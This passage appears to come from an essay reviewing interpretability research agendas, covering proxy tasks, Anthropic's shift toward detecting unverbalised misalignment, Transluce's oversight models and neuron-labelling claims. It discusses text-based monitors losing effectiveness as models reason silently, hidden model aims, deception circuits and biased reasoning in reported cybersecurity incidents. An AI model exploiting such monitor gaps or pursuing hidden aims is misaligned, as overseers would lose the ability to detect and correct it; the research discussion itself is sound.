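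The risk is that the proxy doesn't resemble the real problem. Barez and colleagues list proxy fidelity among the field's open problems. Audits of planted behaviours have this weakness, since the tool that was best at finding a quirk trained in through documents was almost useless for finding one trained in through conversations. If understanding a future failure requires a detailed account of the mechanism, a team that has worked only on tasks with quick feedback may not have one.

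Anthropic's team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. According to Lindsey, the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now gives more weight to research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues to do basic science at different levels of abstraction.

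Lindsey argues that reading a model's output and reasoning may become less effective. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a text-based monitor may have less to read. Investigations also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and interpretability is a natural way to study that.

The cybersecurity incidents show that this work is needed, but they are weaker evidence that current methods can do it. The activation evidence was weak, and Anthropic found no single root cause in its training for the biased reasoning. Its best lead was the behavioural finding that adding more alignment training environments reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. Lindsey lists improving, evaluating and deploying activation-based monitors among the urgent tasks. A developer that deploys them before measuring their error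 rates could be falsely reassured.

Transluce expects more from training specialised models. It aims to build "Oversight Foundation Models" that are superhuman at quantifying, testing and answering questions about other models' behaviour. It described this plan in *Oversight Assistants: Turning Compute into Understanding* in January 2026 and *Foundation Models for Oversight* in July. The activation oracles and concept decoders described earlier are part of the same programme.

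This approach is attractive because developers can already turn more computing power into more capable models, and oversight that depends on expert time will fall behind them. A specialised model can also learn from questions that experiments can settle. Transluce published *Scaling Laws for Finetuning Effect Prediction* in November, and researchers can easily check such predictions by fine-tuning the model. But the most important questions, such as whether a model has a hidden aim, have no known answers to train on. Superhuman performance on the questions people can check is some reason to trust an oversight model on the others, but nobody can measure how much trust it justifies.

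A fourth view is that automation makes the original aim of fully understanding a network realistic again. This requires the network's parts to have reasonably simple meanings, and someone to describe them all. Automation helps only with the describing. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire addresses the first requirement in work that Mowshowitz discusses in *I Can See Everything*. He argues that much of the classic evidence for superposition was misread, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) have one main function, often with smaller related ones.

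If he is right, labelling every neuron would be much more worthwhile than the early scores suggested, and the benefits could be large. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a future in which developers switch off the parts of a model responsible for deception and supervise it in real time with something like a near-perfect brain scan. Neither pragmatic programme offers anything so general.

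Mowshowitz considers the work important but overstated, and warns that the 90 per cent is not directly comparable with the 1.7 per cent that others have compared it with. The claim also allows for a neuron to have other uses at low activations, and those may be what matters in an ordinary answer. A list of what each neuron does would not show how neurons work together. In the circuit experiments, agents often described a component plausibly but designed tests that couldn't show whether the description was right. Chris Olah of Anthropic, quoted by Hyperdimensional, has also raised the possibility that a large part of the neural network universe is "effectively unobservable dark matter". A release decision could depend on a mechanism in that part, and even a complete set of neuron labels would not reveal it.
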